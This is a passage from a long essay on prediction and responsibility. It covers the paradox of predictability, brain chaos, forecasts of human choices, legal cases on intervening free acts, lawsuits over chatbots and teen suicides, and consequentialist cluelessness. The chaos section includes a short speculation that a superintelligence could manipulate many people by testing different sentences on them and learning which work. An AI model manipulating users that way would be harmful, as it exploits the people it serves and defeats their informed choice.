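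A year later, Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, objected that the proof depends on a hidden premise about how much calculation each side can do. To predict her choice, the predictor has to work through her reasoning, which includes her attempt to copy his. Suppose this takes him an hour more computing time than she has, and copying his calculation takes her an hour more than he has. If he has ten hours and she has nine, he finishes and she doesn't, so she never learns the prediction and can't deliberately defy it. If he has nine and she has ten, he can't finish and has to guess. Scriven's proof requires both of them to finish, which is impossible in this case.

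Lewis and Richardson do not prove that the two requirements always conflict in this way. They say that nobody has given any reason to think the requirements compatible, and that Scriven's strange conclusion is a reason to doubt that they are. They accept that for every predictor there could be some chooser he can't predict. But for every chooser there could also be a predictor who can predict her, and Scriven wanted a chooser whom no possible predictor could predict. Giving her unlimited time doesn't help, since the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then neither might ever stop calculating.

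Their objection matters more when the predictor is a powerful AI system than when it is a human. A voter cannot reproduce a calculation that runs on thousands of chips, so Scriven's strategy would not protect her from such a system. She would do better to toss a coin or find out what the system has predicted.

### Predictors inside and outside the world

If she hears the prediction, she has nothing to calculate. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, use this version to avoid the dispute about computing. A machine has to print 0 or 1 as its prediction of her vote. She reads the printout, and some time later she votes the other way. If P is the prediction and A is her action, the machine succeeds only if P = A, but her defiance guarantees that A = 1 − P. Together these give

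P = 1 − P,

and the only solution is P = ½, which isn't on the ballot paper. Rummens and Cuypers allow the machine infinitely precise data and as much computing power as it likes, and it still fails, because it has to print its answer before she votes. The voter needn't be human. A short program that outputs 1 when it receives 0, and 0 when it receives 1, would defeat the machine just as well.

An observer outside the universe who knew its starting state and its laws could predict both the machine and the voter. For example, if the machine prints 0 whenever it can't find a consistent answer, the observer would correctly calculate that the machine will print 0 and the voter will choose 1.

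Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. The laws and the starting state fix both what the machine prints and how she votes. The outside observer's prediction is a third quantity, which the observer is free to set equal to her vote. The machine's prediction is the printout itself, which is already fixed, so the requirement that it match her vote is an extra condition that the world may or may not satisfy. Determinism therefore guarantees that an outside observer could predict everything, but it doesn't guarantee this for an embedded predictor, which is part of the world it predicts.

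The machine may even be able to calculate how she will vote. If it prints 0, for example, it can work out that she will choose 1. But it can't print 1 as its prediction, because she would then choose 0.

Rummens and Cuypers suggest that when an action depends on a prediction in this way, a correct prediction will usually be impossible. This seems too strong. With two options, her vote could follow one of four rules: always vote 0, always vote 1, obey the printout, or defy it. Only defying it makes a correct announcement impossible. With more options, a larger share of the possible rules make every announcement false, but that share never exceeds about 37%. People also don't pick rules at random. Someone who hears that she will eat lunch today will usually eat lunch. Rummens and Cuypers expect people to defy a prediction only in certain conditions, such as when they discover that the predictor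 wants to manipulate them.

A voter who always defies predictions is also easy to control. Anyone who wants her to vote yes can announce that she will vote no. The announcement is false, but the person who made it privately predicted her vote correctly and also caused it. This works much less well when she has ten options, because the announcement rules out only one. Scriven points out that the number of predictors she can be sure of proving wrong is one less than the number of options she has. If two commentators announce opposite votes, one of them will be right.

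### Does the paradox concern determinism?

The philosopher Jenann Ismael thinks the paradox corrects a common misunderstanding of determinism. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), she imagines a box that has a red light and a green light and flashes whichever one the predictor did not name. Anyone could build such a box in a deterministic world, so she concludes that determinism doesn't guarantee that a perfect predictor could exist inside that world.

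She also gives a physical reason. Nothing travels faster than light, so a predictor can only use information that has had time to reach it. To be certain what a woman will do tomorrow, it would have to know about everything that could affect her before then, including light that is now up to 26 billion kilometres away. In Newton's physics, which sets no speed limit, the predictor would have to know that its list of everything in the universe was complete, and no number of observations could prove that.

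Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that the predictor doesn't need certainty, because it might guess. If it guesses correctly that its list is complete, its calculation ought to give the right colour, yet the box will flash the colour it didn't predict. Dorst therefore looks for the explanation in the nature of laws. He favours the view that laws merely summarize everything that ever happens, as a melody consists of its notes and doesn't produce them. On this view, the box's flash is part of what the laws summarize, so a predictor that calculated correctly from the true starting state and still got the colour wrong can't have had the true laws. He accepts that this solution seems to require that future events don't exist yet, which many philosophers deny.

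Victor Gijsbers instead traces the paradox to undecidability, meaning that no step-by-step method can answer every question of a certain kind. The classic example is Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a tester existed, someone could write a program that ran the tester on itself and then did the opposite of what the tester predicted. In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens (2022) accepts that Gijsbers has constructed a valid example of this sort, but finds its conditions artificial and denies that undecidability explains every case. The machine that prints 0 by default supports Rummens, because everyone involved can work out exactly what will happen, yet the machine still can't announce it correctly.

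There may be nothing to explain. Dorst reports an argument by Garrett and Joaquin (2021) that the situation is logically impossible. Nobody can correctly announce the behaviour of a box that makes every announcement false, just as nobody can meet a married bachelor. Dorst agrees that there is no true paradox but would still prefer an explanation if one is available.

If Garrett and Joaquin are right, the paradox shows very little about determinism, and one of Dorst's examples supports this. He imagines that you find a stone tablet in your garden on which God has written everything that will ever happen. If you read out the colour that the tablet gives for the box, the box flashes the other colour. The same contradiction would arise in a world whose laws left much to chance, because it requires only a correct prediction, an announcement and a device that reliably does something other than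 what is announced.

Ismael's account is still useful for forecasting because it separates three kinds of failure: ignorance, disturbance and what she calls interference (Ismael, 2024, *Author Response to Commentaries*). If a wall blocks your view, you are ignorant of a fact that is there to be known. If you let some air out of a tyre while measuring its pressure, you disturb a fact that was there before you measured it. Interference occurs when the fact isn't settled independently of the prediction, as when an election forecast affects how people vote. A better view would remove the ignorance and a better gauge would reduce the disturbance, but neither would help a machine name the right colour for the box.

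Interference sometimes makes a prediction correct. If someone asks a computer which answer it is about to display, whatever it displays will be correct. Ismael compares this to a person asking herself what she will decide. Her decision is hard for anyone else to predict, but she settles the question by deciding. Likewise, an AI system that must forecast the results of its own choices can decide what it will do, and needs to predict only how the rest of the world will respond.

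### Keeping the prediction secret

An obvious way to avoid the paradox is to keep the machine's prediction secret until after the vote. A voter who doesn't know the prediction can't deliberately do the opposite. If she has less computing power than the machine, she also can't work out the prediction herself in the way Scriven imagined.

But people usually make predictions in order to use them, and using a prediction can reveal it. Scriven describes an insurance agent who refuses collision cover to a driver with a terrible record. The agent doesn't say that the driver will probably have another serious accident, but the refusal makes the prediction obvious, and the driver may take more care and prove him wrong. Rummens makes the general point that a predictor who secretly exploits a forecast still has to deal with the person it concerns, who may discover the forecast from those dealings.

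How much this matters depends on whether she can find out what was predicted. Suppose a clinic predicts which patients will miss their appointments. If it sends every patient a reminder, the reminders reveal nothing about the prediction. If it sends reminders only to the patients it expects to miss their appointments, they may find out when they learn that their friends didn't get one. If it books a second patient into the same slot, the first will find out only if he turns up, and by then the forecast is already wrong. The clinic can therefore often act on its forecasts without revealing them in time to change what patients do.

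A forecast can also remain accurate after the person it concerns learns of it. The insurance agent's customer, who isn't trying to prove the agent wrong, may keep driving badly because he thinks the agent is mistaken, or because he resolves to slow down and then forgets. To falsify a prediction, a person has to learn of it in time, want to act against it, and be able to. The box with two lights easily meets the equivalent conditions, but someone whom a doctor expects to start smoking again may find it very hard to act against the prediction.

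### Chaos in the brain

People usually hear no prediction of what they will do, but AI Impacts argues that chaos still makes some of their behaviour impossible to predict. Its reason is that the Lyapunov time of neural chaos, which measures how fast errors grow, is typically less than a second. The group says that wherever a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physics allows would stop matching the original within a second.

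That last claim doesn't follow from the Lyapunov time alone. The pinball stayed predictable for about 19 Lyapunov times because the player knew its starting position very precisely. If a brain's Lyapunov time were half a second, and a copy began with errors a billion times smaller than the normal variation in the brain's activity, the copy would match the brain for about ten seconds. That still wouldn't help anyone predict how a person will vote next month.

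AI Impacts qualifies the claim with three reasons why people are often predictable. First, the parts of the brain that matter for a given action may not behave chaotically. Researchers have found both chaotic and orderly behaviour in single neurons and small networks, but they can seldom distinguish chaos from noise in recordings of the whole brain. Second, chaotic activity can have stable statistics, as the weather does. Third, one person can predict another by imagining herself in the other's place, since their brains work in similar ways. The group suggests that such rough intuitions may predict someone better than a detailed simulation of her neurons, just as long-run averages predict the weather far ahead better than a detailed simulation does.

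The group concludes from this that a superintelligence might find people harder to manipulate than many expect, because it couldn't test a thousand sentences on an exact copy of someone's brain and then use the one that worked. This is a good argument that it couldn't perfectly control one person in a single conversation. The argument is much weaker for a system that talks to a million people, since it could try different sentences on different people and learn which work more often.

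### Habits and choices on record

The statistics of human behaviour are often very stable. Chaoming Song and colleagues (2010) studied three months of mobile phone records showing roughly where each of 50,000 people was from hour to hour. They estimated from the order and frequency of each person's visits to different places that the best possible method could correctly predict her next location 93% of the time on average. People who regularly travelled long distances were about as predictable as those who stayed near home.

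The 93% figure is a ceiling that Song and colleagues calculated from the regularity of people's movements, and no forecaster had achieved it. It is high partly because people spend most hours at home or at work, and a phone mast covers a wide area. The remaining 7% amounts to nearly two hours a day. If a woman's unusual decisions fall mostly within those hours, a forecaster could score 93% and still miss most of what makes her week different from the last one. But the figure does show that rapid chaos in neurons, if it exists, doesn't prevent people from keeping regular routines.

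Deliberate choices are a harder test. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a language model they had trained further on more than ten million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, including gambles, memory tasks and learning games. In nearly all the experiments, Centaur outperformed psychologists' existing models at predicting the choices of people whose data it had not seen.

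Critics doubt that Centaur works anything like a human mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and others pointed out that it can recall far longer strings of digits than people normally can. This criticism matters even to a forecaster who cares only about accurate predictions, because a model that matches people's answers for the wrong reasons may fail in situations unlike its training data. Its predictions can also be better than those of older models without being accurate, and choosing between two gambles in a laboratory is very different from deciding whether to leave a husband.

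For decisions of that size, asking people may work better than modelling them. In the Dutch contest to predict births, the most useful information in the survey was whether and when people intended to have a child. A forecaster who asks people what they intend doesn't have to simulate anyone's brain, because they do the deliberating themselves. This works only if they have already decided and are willing to tell her.

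### Free choices that forecasters get right

None of this depends on whether people have free will. In *The Paradox of Predictability* (2016), Ismael asks readers to imagine hearing their own voluntary action predicted by someone who claims to know all the laws of nature and the initial conditions of the universe. Most people think they could make it their policy to do the opposite, and that nothing would stop them from carrying it out. Ismael argues that they are right even if determinism is true. But the box with two lights can also do the opposite of what is predicted, and nobody thinks it has free will.

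Rummens and Cuypers conclude that unpredictability is neither sufficient nor necessary for freedom. If someone predicts that you will help your neighbour mend his shed tomorrow, and you see no good reason not to, you can help him freely and the prediction will come true. They suggest that even in a deterministic world, people keep "take-it-or-leave-it control" over the predictions they hear. A person can consider a prediction, along with who made it and why, and decide whether to act as predicted.

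Compatibilists, who think that free will can exist in a deterministic world, can accept all of this. Libertarians think that free choices are not determined in advance, so even an observer who knew all the laws couldn't be certain what a free person would do. Libertarians can still expect a woman who has visited her mother every Sunday for ten years to visit her this Sunday, because she has the same reasons and usually acts on them. And if nobody has free will, a defiant voter will still falsify the forecasts she hears. On all three views, forecasters can't correctly tell someone what she will choose if she intends to defy the forecast and is able to, but they can often predict the choices of people who never hear the forecast.

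A hospital scheduling system that gives 200 patients appointments at six in the morning can predict that many will miss them, even though each patient could come. This prediction doesn't require identifying which patients will stay away, or a theory of free will. If the system doesn't disclose the prediction, no patient will come just to prove it wrong.

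## When another person's free choice comes between act and harm

Being able to foresee a choice is different from being responsible for its results. A hospital that expects many patients to miss their six o'clock appointments can still say that those patients chose to stay in bed. People easily confuse foresight with responsibility because other people's choices have usually been hard to foresee, so someone who can say "I couldn't have known what she would do" seldom needs to add that it was her decision anyway.

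Someone who foresaw a harm can still argue that another person's free choice caused it. A barman who knows that one of his regulars drives home drunk every Friday can't claim to be surprised when she hits a tree, but he can say that she is an adult and that nobody made her drive. Whether this argument succeeds depends on why a free choice should end someone else's responsibility, and judges have had to decide that in cases where the choice was easy to foresee.

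### Free, deliberate and informed

In law, an intervening act is a later act that may end the first actor's responsibility. The best-known account is in *Causation in the Law*, by the Oxford legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. In *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026), the Court of Appeal quoted their principle that the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility. The principle applies only if the second person intends to exploit the situation the first created and the two are not acting together. If a shopkeeper sells a kitchen knife and the customer kills his brother with it, the customer caused the death and the shopkeeper did not, even though the killing depended on the sale.

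Honoré restated the reasons in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005). When people explain an event, they look for something abnormal or for a deliberate act meant to bring it about. They explain a barn fire by citing the arsonist, not the farmer who stored hay there. Honoré also thinks people need this limit to have a sense of who they are. Without it, a student's exam success would belong equally to her parents, teachers, doctor and whoever paid her grant.

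The English lawyer Glanville Williams defended the same view in 1989. He accepted that I may make you much more likely to do something by urging you to do it, but denied that I cause you to do it in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil. He was proposing a rule for assigning responsibility. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article about his work, notes that he did not offer it as a scientific theory. He knew that researchers study the causes of human behaviour. Evidence that people are predictable therefore does not refute his rule.

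Honoré reports two objections to the principle. One is that it is too vague to settle difficult cases, and that judges who apply it are really deciding whom to hold liable. The other is that what best explains a harm need not determine who should pay for it.

### A syringe and a bottle of whisky

Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for Marco Bosque, who paid him, injected himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter in 1997, and he received a five-year sentence, according to *Kennedy, Simon*, a summary by the CCRC, which reviews possible miscarriages of justice in England. A witness said that Kennedy took only seconds to fill the syringe and hand it over, and that Bosque used it immediately.

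In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction. Asked when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely and voluntarily takes the drug himself and dies, the judges answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never." Supplying heroin was still a crime, but Kennedy had not caused the death.

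Kennedy had good reason to expect that a man who had just bought a syringe of heroin would inject it. The ruling rests entirely on the view that Bosque's choice made the injection his own act, so it doesn't support the idea that free choices are hard to foresee. *Novus Actus and Beyond* describes Bosque as a strange example of someone choosing freely, since philosophers often use the addict reaching for his drug to illustrate a choice that isn't free.

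The Lords recognised exceptions for children, for people who are not fully responsible for their actions, and for cases of duress, deception or mistake. The case of Benjamin Field shows how much deception the exception requires. Field pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher of 69, and stood to inherit from him. He admitted secretly drugging Farquhar over several months. Farquhar died in 2015 after drinking strong whisky and taking a sedative. Field denied killing him, but a jury convicted him of murder in 2019. The trial judge had told the jurors they could treat Field's giving him the drink as a cause of death unless Farquhar knew Field meant it to kill him.

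When the Court of Appeal dismissed an appeal in 2021, it compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the sea because a false friend has promised to rescue him. A different panel of the court rejected the comparison in 2026. The false promise makes swimming more dangerous than the swimmer believes, but there was no evidence that Farquhar drank because he was counting on Field's help. He knew he was drinking whisky, so his decision was informed even though he didn't know what Field wanted.

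The Supreme Court agreed later that year, according to LBC's *Church warden jailed over murder of retired teacher to face retrial*. Lord Leggatt said another person's intention doesn't make a large amount of whisky more likely to kill. Field now faces a retrial. The Court of Appeal said a murder charge would be straightforward if prosecutors could prove that Field had secretly given Farquhar the sedative, intending him to drink and die. Farquhar would then not have known what he was taking, or how dangerous it made the whisky.

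A choice can therefore be informed in English law even if someone else foresaw it, hoped for it and encouraged it. The chooser has to know what he is doing and how dangerous it is, but not that someone has predicted his choice.

### Expecting what someone will do

The philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected Hart and Honoré's principle. He held that the more expectable a person's act is, the less likely it is to break the causal connection, whether or not the act is voluntary. *Novus Actus and Beyond* interprets "expectable" as covering both what people generally do in such a situation and acts that would surprise most observers but that the first actor expected because of special knowledge about the person.

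This disagreement matters for an AI system that knows its users well. If Hart and Honoré are right, learning more about a user doesn't make the system responsible for what that user freely does, but it may if Feinberg is right.

His view handles some cases better. In 2015 a woman threw acid over her former partner as he slept, leaving him in constant pain and severely disabled. After hopes of improvement ended, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it is legal, and doctors carried it out. He and the doctors made careful, informed decisions, which on Hart and Honoré's principle suggests that the attacker did not cause his death. *Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that the decision belonged to her at least as much as to him, because only extreme pressure could have driven such a resilient man to it. The Court of Appeal told the trial judge to ask the jury whether his suicide had been reasonably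 foreseeable at the time of the attack, and the jury did not convict her of murder.

But expectability alone would make too many people responsible for what others choose to do. A supermarket chain that sells a million bottles of whisky can be nearly certain that some customers will drink themselves to death, yet few people would say that it killed them. Feinberg can answer that selling a bottle is a very slight stimulus, so the drinking comes mainly from the drinker. But *Novus Actus and Beyond* adds that someone who deliberately exploits a person's known weakness can't escape responsibility by pointing out how little pressure it took. A shop that used purchase records to find people trying to give up alcohol, then sent them vouchers for whisky, would be much harder to defend than the supermarket, because it would be using what it knew to make the deaths it foresaw more likely.

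### The boys on Brownsea Island

Courts sometimes hold people liable for failing to prevent another person's free choice. The House of Lords case *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970) concerned a group of boys from a borstal, a type of youth prison, who were working on Brownsea Island on the south coast of England in September 1962, supervised by three officers. Seven of the boys escaped during the night, boarded a yacht, cast it adrift and did damage that cost about £1,304 to repair. The yacht's owners claimed that the officers had gone to bed and left the boys unsupervised.

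The Home Office, the ministry responsible for the officers, argued that nobody can be liable for a wrong committed by another person who is of full age and capacity and is not acting on their behalf. This is a strong form of the claim that a free choice ends other people's responsibility. The House of Lords rejected the argument and held that the officers could owe the yacht's owners a duty of care. Lord Reid thought that the first person could remain liable only if the intervening human act was at least "something very likely to happen", as it was here, since boys escaping from an island at night would very probably take a boat.

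Lord Reid's standard is stricter than ordinary foreseeability, which can include quite unlikely outcomes. In *Causation, Care and Criminals*, the legal scholar Weinrib found this startling and objected that Lord Reid had replaced foreseeability with likelihood and had relied on only two of the many earlier cases about intervening acts.

If likelihood is the test, better prediction can create liability where there was none. An officer who knows only that one boy in twenty tries to escape has little reason to think that any particular boy will. If a reliable system told him that one boy had a 90% chance of escaping that night, the escape would be very likely and he would have less excuse for going to bed.

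The decision also limited the officers' duty in a way that better prediction doesn't change. Another of the judges, Lord Diplock, said the officers owed a duty only to people with property near the place of detention that the boys were likely to steal or damage while avoiding immediate capture. If one of the boys robbed a London shopkeeper a year later, the shopkeeper would have no claim, even if the officers could have foreseen that the boy would go on stealing.

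### A threat made to a therapist

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the therapist could identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar, but nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. Poddar killed her two months later, and her parents sued.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that Prosenjit Poddar's therapists could be liable after he killed Tatiana Tarasoff. The Los Angeles Times' *Doctor-Patient Secrecy Has Its Limits* quotes the rule that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient seriously threatens someone with violence must "use reasonable care to protect the intended victim". The killing was Poddar's own act, but that didn't rule out the therapists' liability,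 because their duty was meant to protect Tarasoff from that act.

The therapists' side argued that predictions of violence are too unreliable to support a duty. The court replied that therapists need only show the skill normal in their profession, and that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. It added that unreliability was hardly a defense for therapists who had in fact predicted the violence.

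Mosk, one of the judges in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*, accepted the result only for that last reason. He objected to holding therapists liable for violence that they "should have" predicted by professional standards. Under his approach, a therapist would have to act on a prediction but would not be liable for failing to make one. In 1985, California's legislature moved in a similar direction by largely confining this liability to cases in which a patient has communicated a serious threat against an identifiable victim.

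The parties settled, so no jury decided whether a warning would have saved Tarasoff. The Los Angeles Times reports that California's attorney general later relied on the ruling when advising that structural engineers must warn the public about buildings that could collapse. Unlike a therapist predicting violence, an engineer predicting a collapse doesn't have to account for anyone's free will, but both have the same reason to warn people.

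### How well anyone can predict violence

The doubts about therapists' predictions were reasonable. The psychologist John Monahan reviewed the evidence in 1981 and concluded that at most one in three predictions of violence by psychiatrists and psychologists were right. Later research was somewhat more encouraging. In 1993 Charles Lidz, Edward Mulvey and William Gardner reported on psychiatric emergency patients they had followed for six months. Of the patients who had worried clinicians, 53% became violent, compared with 36% of similar patients who had not, though the clinicians did no better than chance with female patients.

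Many clinicians now use structured checklists of risk factors such as age, past violence and drug use. Seena Fazel and colleagues (2012) pooled results from 73 groups containing 24,827 people. Of the people whom checklists for violence rated moderate or high risk, 41% went on to be violent, while 91% of those rated low risk did not. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Monahan's, because they depend on how common violence is in the group.

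Machine learning has improved predictions of violence only modestly. Menger and colleagues (2019) trained models on clinical notes from two Dutch psychiatric hospitals to predict violence during the first weeks of a patient's stay. The models ranked a patient who became violent above one who did not about 80% of the time at one hospital and 76% at the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer AI models may extract more from such notes, but the notes would still leave out much of what leads to an assault.

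Violence is harder to predict when it is rare. Suppose that 10 of a clinic's 1,000 patients will seriously injure someone this year, and that a test identifies eight of them but also flags 10% of the other 990. Only about one in 13 of the 107 people flagged will seriously injure someone. Locking up all 107 would be a serious injustice, but phoning them to ask how they are would take little effort and might prevent several injuries. How accurate a prediction needs to be therefore depends on how it will be used, and the evidence that violence is hard to predict is a stronger objection to detaining people than to taking precautions.

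The therapist in *Tarasoff* also had better evidence than a checklist, because the patient had told him what he meant to do.

### Which dangers made the act careless

A rule in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, makes these cases easier to compare. It limits a person's liability to harms that result from the risks that made her conduct wrongful. The same limit applies when another person's act comes between the conduct and the harm.

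Suppose a caretaker leaves the front door of a block of flats unlocked overnight and a burglar walks in. The burglar acts freely, deliberately and with full knowledge, but the caretaker can also be liable, because burglars are the main reason for locking the door. Now suppose the caretaker leaves a bucket on the stairs and an angry tenant hits a neighbour with it. Leaving the bucket there was careless because someone might trip. The assault did not result from that risk, so the caretaker would not normally be liable for it.

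The rule leaves room for argument about how to describe a risk. Honoré gives the example of someone who wrongfully blocks a footpath, forcing a walker to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker falls in, the harm is clearly within the risk. If a passer-by throws him in, most people would blame the passer-by, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether the risk of being pushed differs from the risk of falling. The answer might change if the person who blocked the path knew that a violent man was waiting by the canal.

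Foresight can therefore add to the risks that make an act careless. If the angry tenant had told the caretaker that he would use the bucket as a weapon, the risk of assault would be a reason not to leave it out. Under this rule, whether the first actor should have guarded against the intervening choice matters much more than whether that choice was free.

The Restatement has separate rules for failures to protect people. Someone who has done nothing to create a danger ordinarily has no duty to protect strangers from it, however clearly she foresees it. The exceptions depend on particular relationships, including those between custodians and the people in their custody and between mental health professionals and their patients. These cover the officers on Brownsea Island and the therapists in *Tarasoff*. A neighbour who overheard Poddar's threat through a wall would have foreseen the danger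 as clearly as the therapist did, but would generally have had no legal duty to warn Tatiana Tarasoff, though many people would still think he had a moral one.

### Chatbots and their users

Two American lawsuits, each brought after a teenager's suicide, have raised these questions about chatbots. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act that ends other people's liability for negligence, with exceptions for defendants such as hospitals and jails that had the person in their care.

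In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* she argued that the danger was foreseeable because the company knew its product could harm children when it released it. The company at first argued mainly that the Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument at that stage and let most of the claims proceed, including negligence. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury would decide whether the boy's own act broke the chain of causation.

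In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy rely much more on what the company's systems detected. They allege in their complaint that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. They argue that OpenAI could see the danger and failed to act.

In November 2025, OpenAI filed a response denying liability. It argued that the boy had misused ChatGPT in ways the company could not foresee, had got around its safety measures, and had been at risk before he used ChatGPT. It also said that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help. No court had ruled on causation at that time.

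The software's confidence scores don't establish what the company foresaw. A score of 90% means that a message is very probably about self-harm, not that its writer has a 90% chance of dying, and most people who write such messages do not kill themselves. But a company doesn't need to predict a death to have reason to end a dangerous conversation or offer help, just as a therapist doesn't need to predict one before making a phone call. The 100 suggestions OpenAI cites are evidence that the company took precautions, but also that its system repeatedly detected a risk.

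The defence that the user chose freely is weak in both cases, for reasons unrelated to prediction. The House of Lords' ruling in *Kennedy* covers only informed and responsible adults, and a distressed child is far from that. The ruling also would not bind an American court.

### Choices made without the forecaster's knowledge

Better prediction weakens the excuse that nobody can know what other people will do, but it doesn't refute the judgement that informed adults are responsible for their own choices. Under *Kennedy*, a supplier who could predict with certainty that Bosque would inject himself would be no more responsible for his death than the real supplier was. Anyone who rejects that result has to argue about freedom and fairness, as Feinberg did, because better forecasting can't settle the matter.

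But this judgement protects a forecaster less often than it might seem, because the other person's choice has to be informed. In the example of the postponed operation, the job candidate chose her new house freely, but she didn't choose or foresee her child's injury on that street. If the scheduling system had predicted the injury, her decision was like drinking whisky without knowing about the sedative, even though the system wasn't trying to deceive her.

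Hart and Honoré could still call the accident a coincidence, since they think an abnormal combination of events can also break the causal chain. That is convincing when nobody could have foreseen the accident, but less so if the system foresaw it and could have avoided it by choosing another date that was equally good for everyone. The system's best defence would then be that a hospital has no duty to protect a stranger from traffic. Her decision to move would not excuse the system, because she made it without knowing the one fact that would have changed her mind.

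## Consequences that no one could have foreseen

Every act has effects that nobody could have predicted, and over the centuries these probably matter far more than the effects people plan for. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued that this is a decisive objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. The usual reply is that unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, so we can ignore them when deciding what to do. But if the stakes are high enough, the odds must be almost exactly even for this reply to work.

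### The bandit's mercy

Lenman imagines a bandit called Richard, who raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. Richard kills everyone except Angie, a pregnant woman whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If we judge Richard's one decent act by all its consequences, perhaps he should have killed her too.

The coincidence is less unlikely than it sounds. In *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, Shiller notes that Hitler's family tree has about 2¹⁰⁰ places in Angie's generation, vastly more than the number of people then alive, so many of those people must each fill a great many places. Shiller infers that most people of that era who had any descendants in the twentieth century were ancestors of Hitler.

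Even a trivial act can change who exists later. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves imagines stopping on her way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them arrive at places at slightly different times than they otherwise would have, and they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a change of a few seconds almost always alters which sperm fertilizes the egg. The couple then have a different child, who does different things over a lifetime and affects the timing of other people's days in different ways.

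Shiller estimates that each such change leads to at least two changed people in the next generation, four in the one after, and so on. At that rate, after 33 generations, or within about a thousand years, one changed child would lead to more changed people than there are people alive today. The real spread is probably faster, since people also affect strangers, for example by delaying them in traffic.

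### Lenman's argument

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) breaks the argument into steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Acts that change who exists later normally have enormous effects that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the most important acts, such as killings, change this directly, and a great many trivial acts do so indirectly.
3. The foreseeable consequences of all these acts are therefore a tiny part of their actual consequences.
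4. Consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. If consequentialism is true, we can therefore hardly ever tell whether we are acting rightly.
6. The Holocaust also changed who existed later, so if consequentialism is true, we can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it.
7. But we can easily tell that he did, so consequentialism is false.

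Some consequentialists accept step 5. Joe Slater (2026) suggests that they could admit widespread ignorance and deny that it counts against the truth of their theory. Dorsey (2012) argues in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* that cluelessness should trouble them no more than scepticism troubles people who believe in a real world outside their minds. These replies may save consequentialism as a theory of what makes acts right, but they don't save it as a guide to choosing between acts.

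Another reply narrows what counts as a consequence. We often treat a causal chain as ending when someone else acts voluntarily, and the law sometimes does too. In that sense, Richard did not cause the Holocaust. But the MIT notes doubt that a consequentialist can say this. Our reasons for sending food during a famine don't seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused it.

### Effects that neither fade nor cancel

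The effects of an act may not die away over time, because the number of people whose existence depends on it seems to grow with each generation. The philosopher G. E. Moore suggested something like the opposite in 1903.

We also cannot expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. Suppose an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or cost one life. The total is as likely to be positive as negative, but its average size is about 80 lives, and the chance of an exact balance is less than 1%. Greaves uses this result about random walks to show that the remote effects of helping the old lady will almost certainly outweigh the help itself. The average imbalance grows with the square root of the number of effects, so it gets larger as effects accumulate over time.

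Shiller defends a version of Moore's idea that relies on chance. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a pack doesn't change the odds of drawing any particular card if someone then shuffles the pack thoroughly. If the laws of nature leave some events to chance, two thousand years of such events may have similarly shuffled the possible twentieth centuries. Sparing Angie made it possible for Hitler himself to exist, but it may not have made a dictator like him any more likely.

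Similarly, two simulations of the same climate produce different storms but the same averages. The argument depends on real chance in nature, though, and Shiller accepts that nobody knows whether it exists. The argument also covers only routine acts, so it gives no reason to think that the founder of a religion leaves the odds unchanged.

### Even odds

Most consequentialists who reply to Lenman revise step 4. They say we should choose the act with the highest expected value, which we find by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Greaves accepts that helping the old lady might somehow lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. But for every story in which helping her does this, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. If we give both stories the same probability, they cancel out, and helping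 her has the higher expected value because she needs help now. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which tells us to give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle can lead to contradictions. If you know only that a book's cover has a single colour, the chance that it is red is one half when you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but one tenth when you divide them into ten colours.

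Greaves replies that some restricted form of the principle must be right, though nobody has worked out exactly what the restrictions are. It would be arbitrary to put the chance of heads at 90% for a coin you know nothing about, and doctors rely on statistics that start from similar assumptions. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that we cannot defend the principle independently, but argues that we cannot make rational decisions without it. Greaves has the better answer in the case of the old lady, because each story there has an exact counterpart, so we don't have to choose how to divide up the possibilities.

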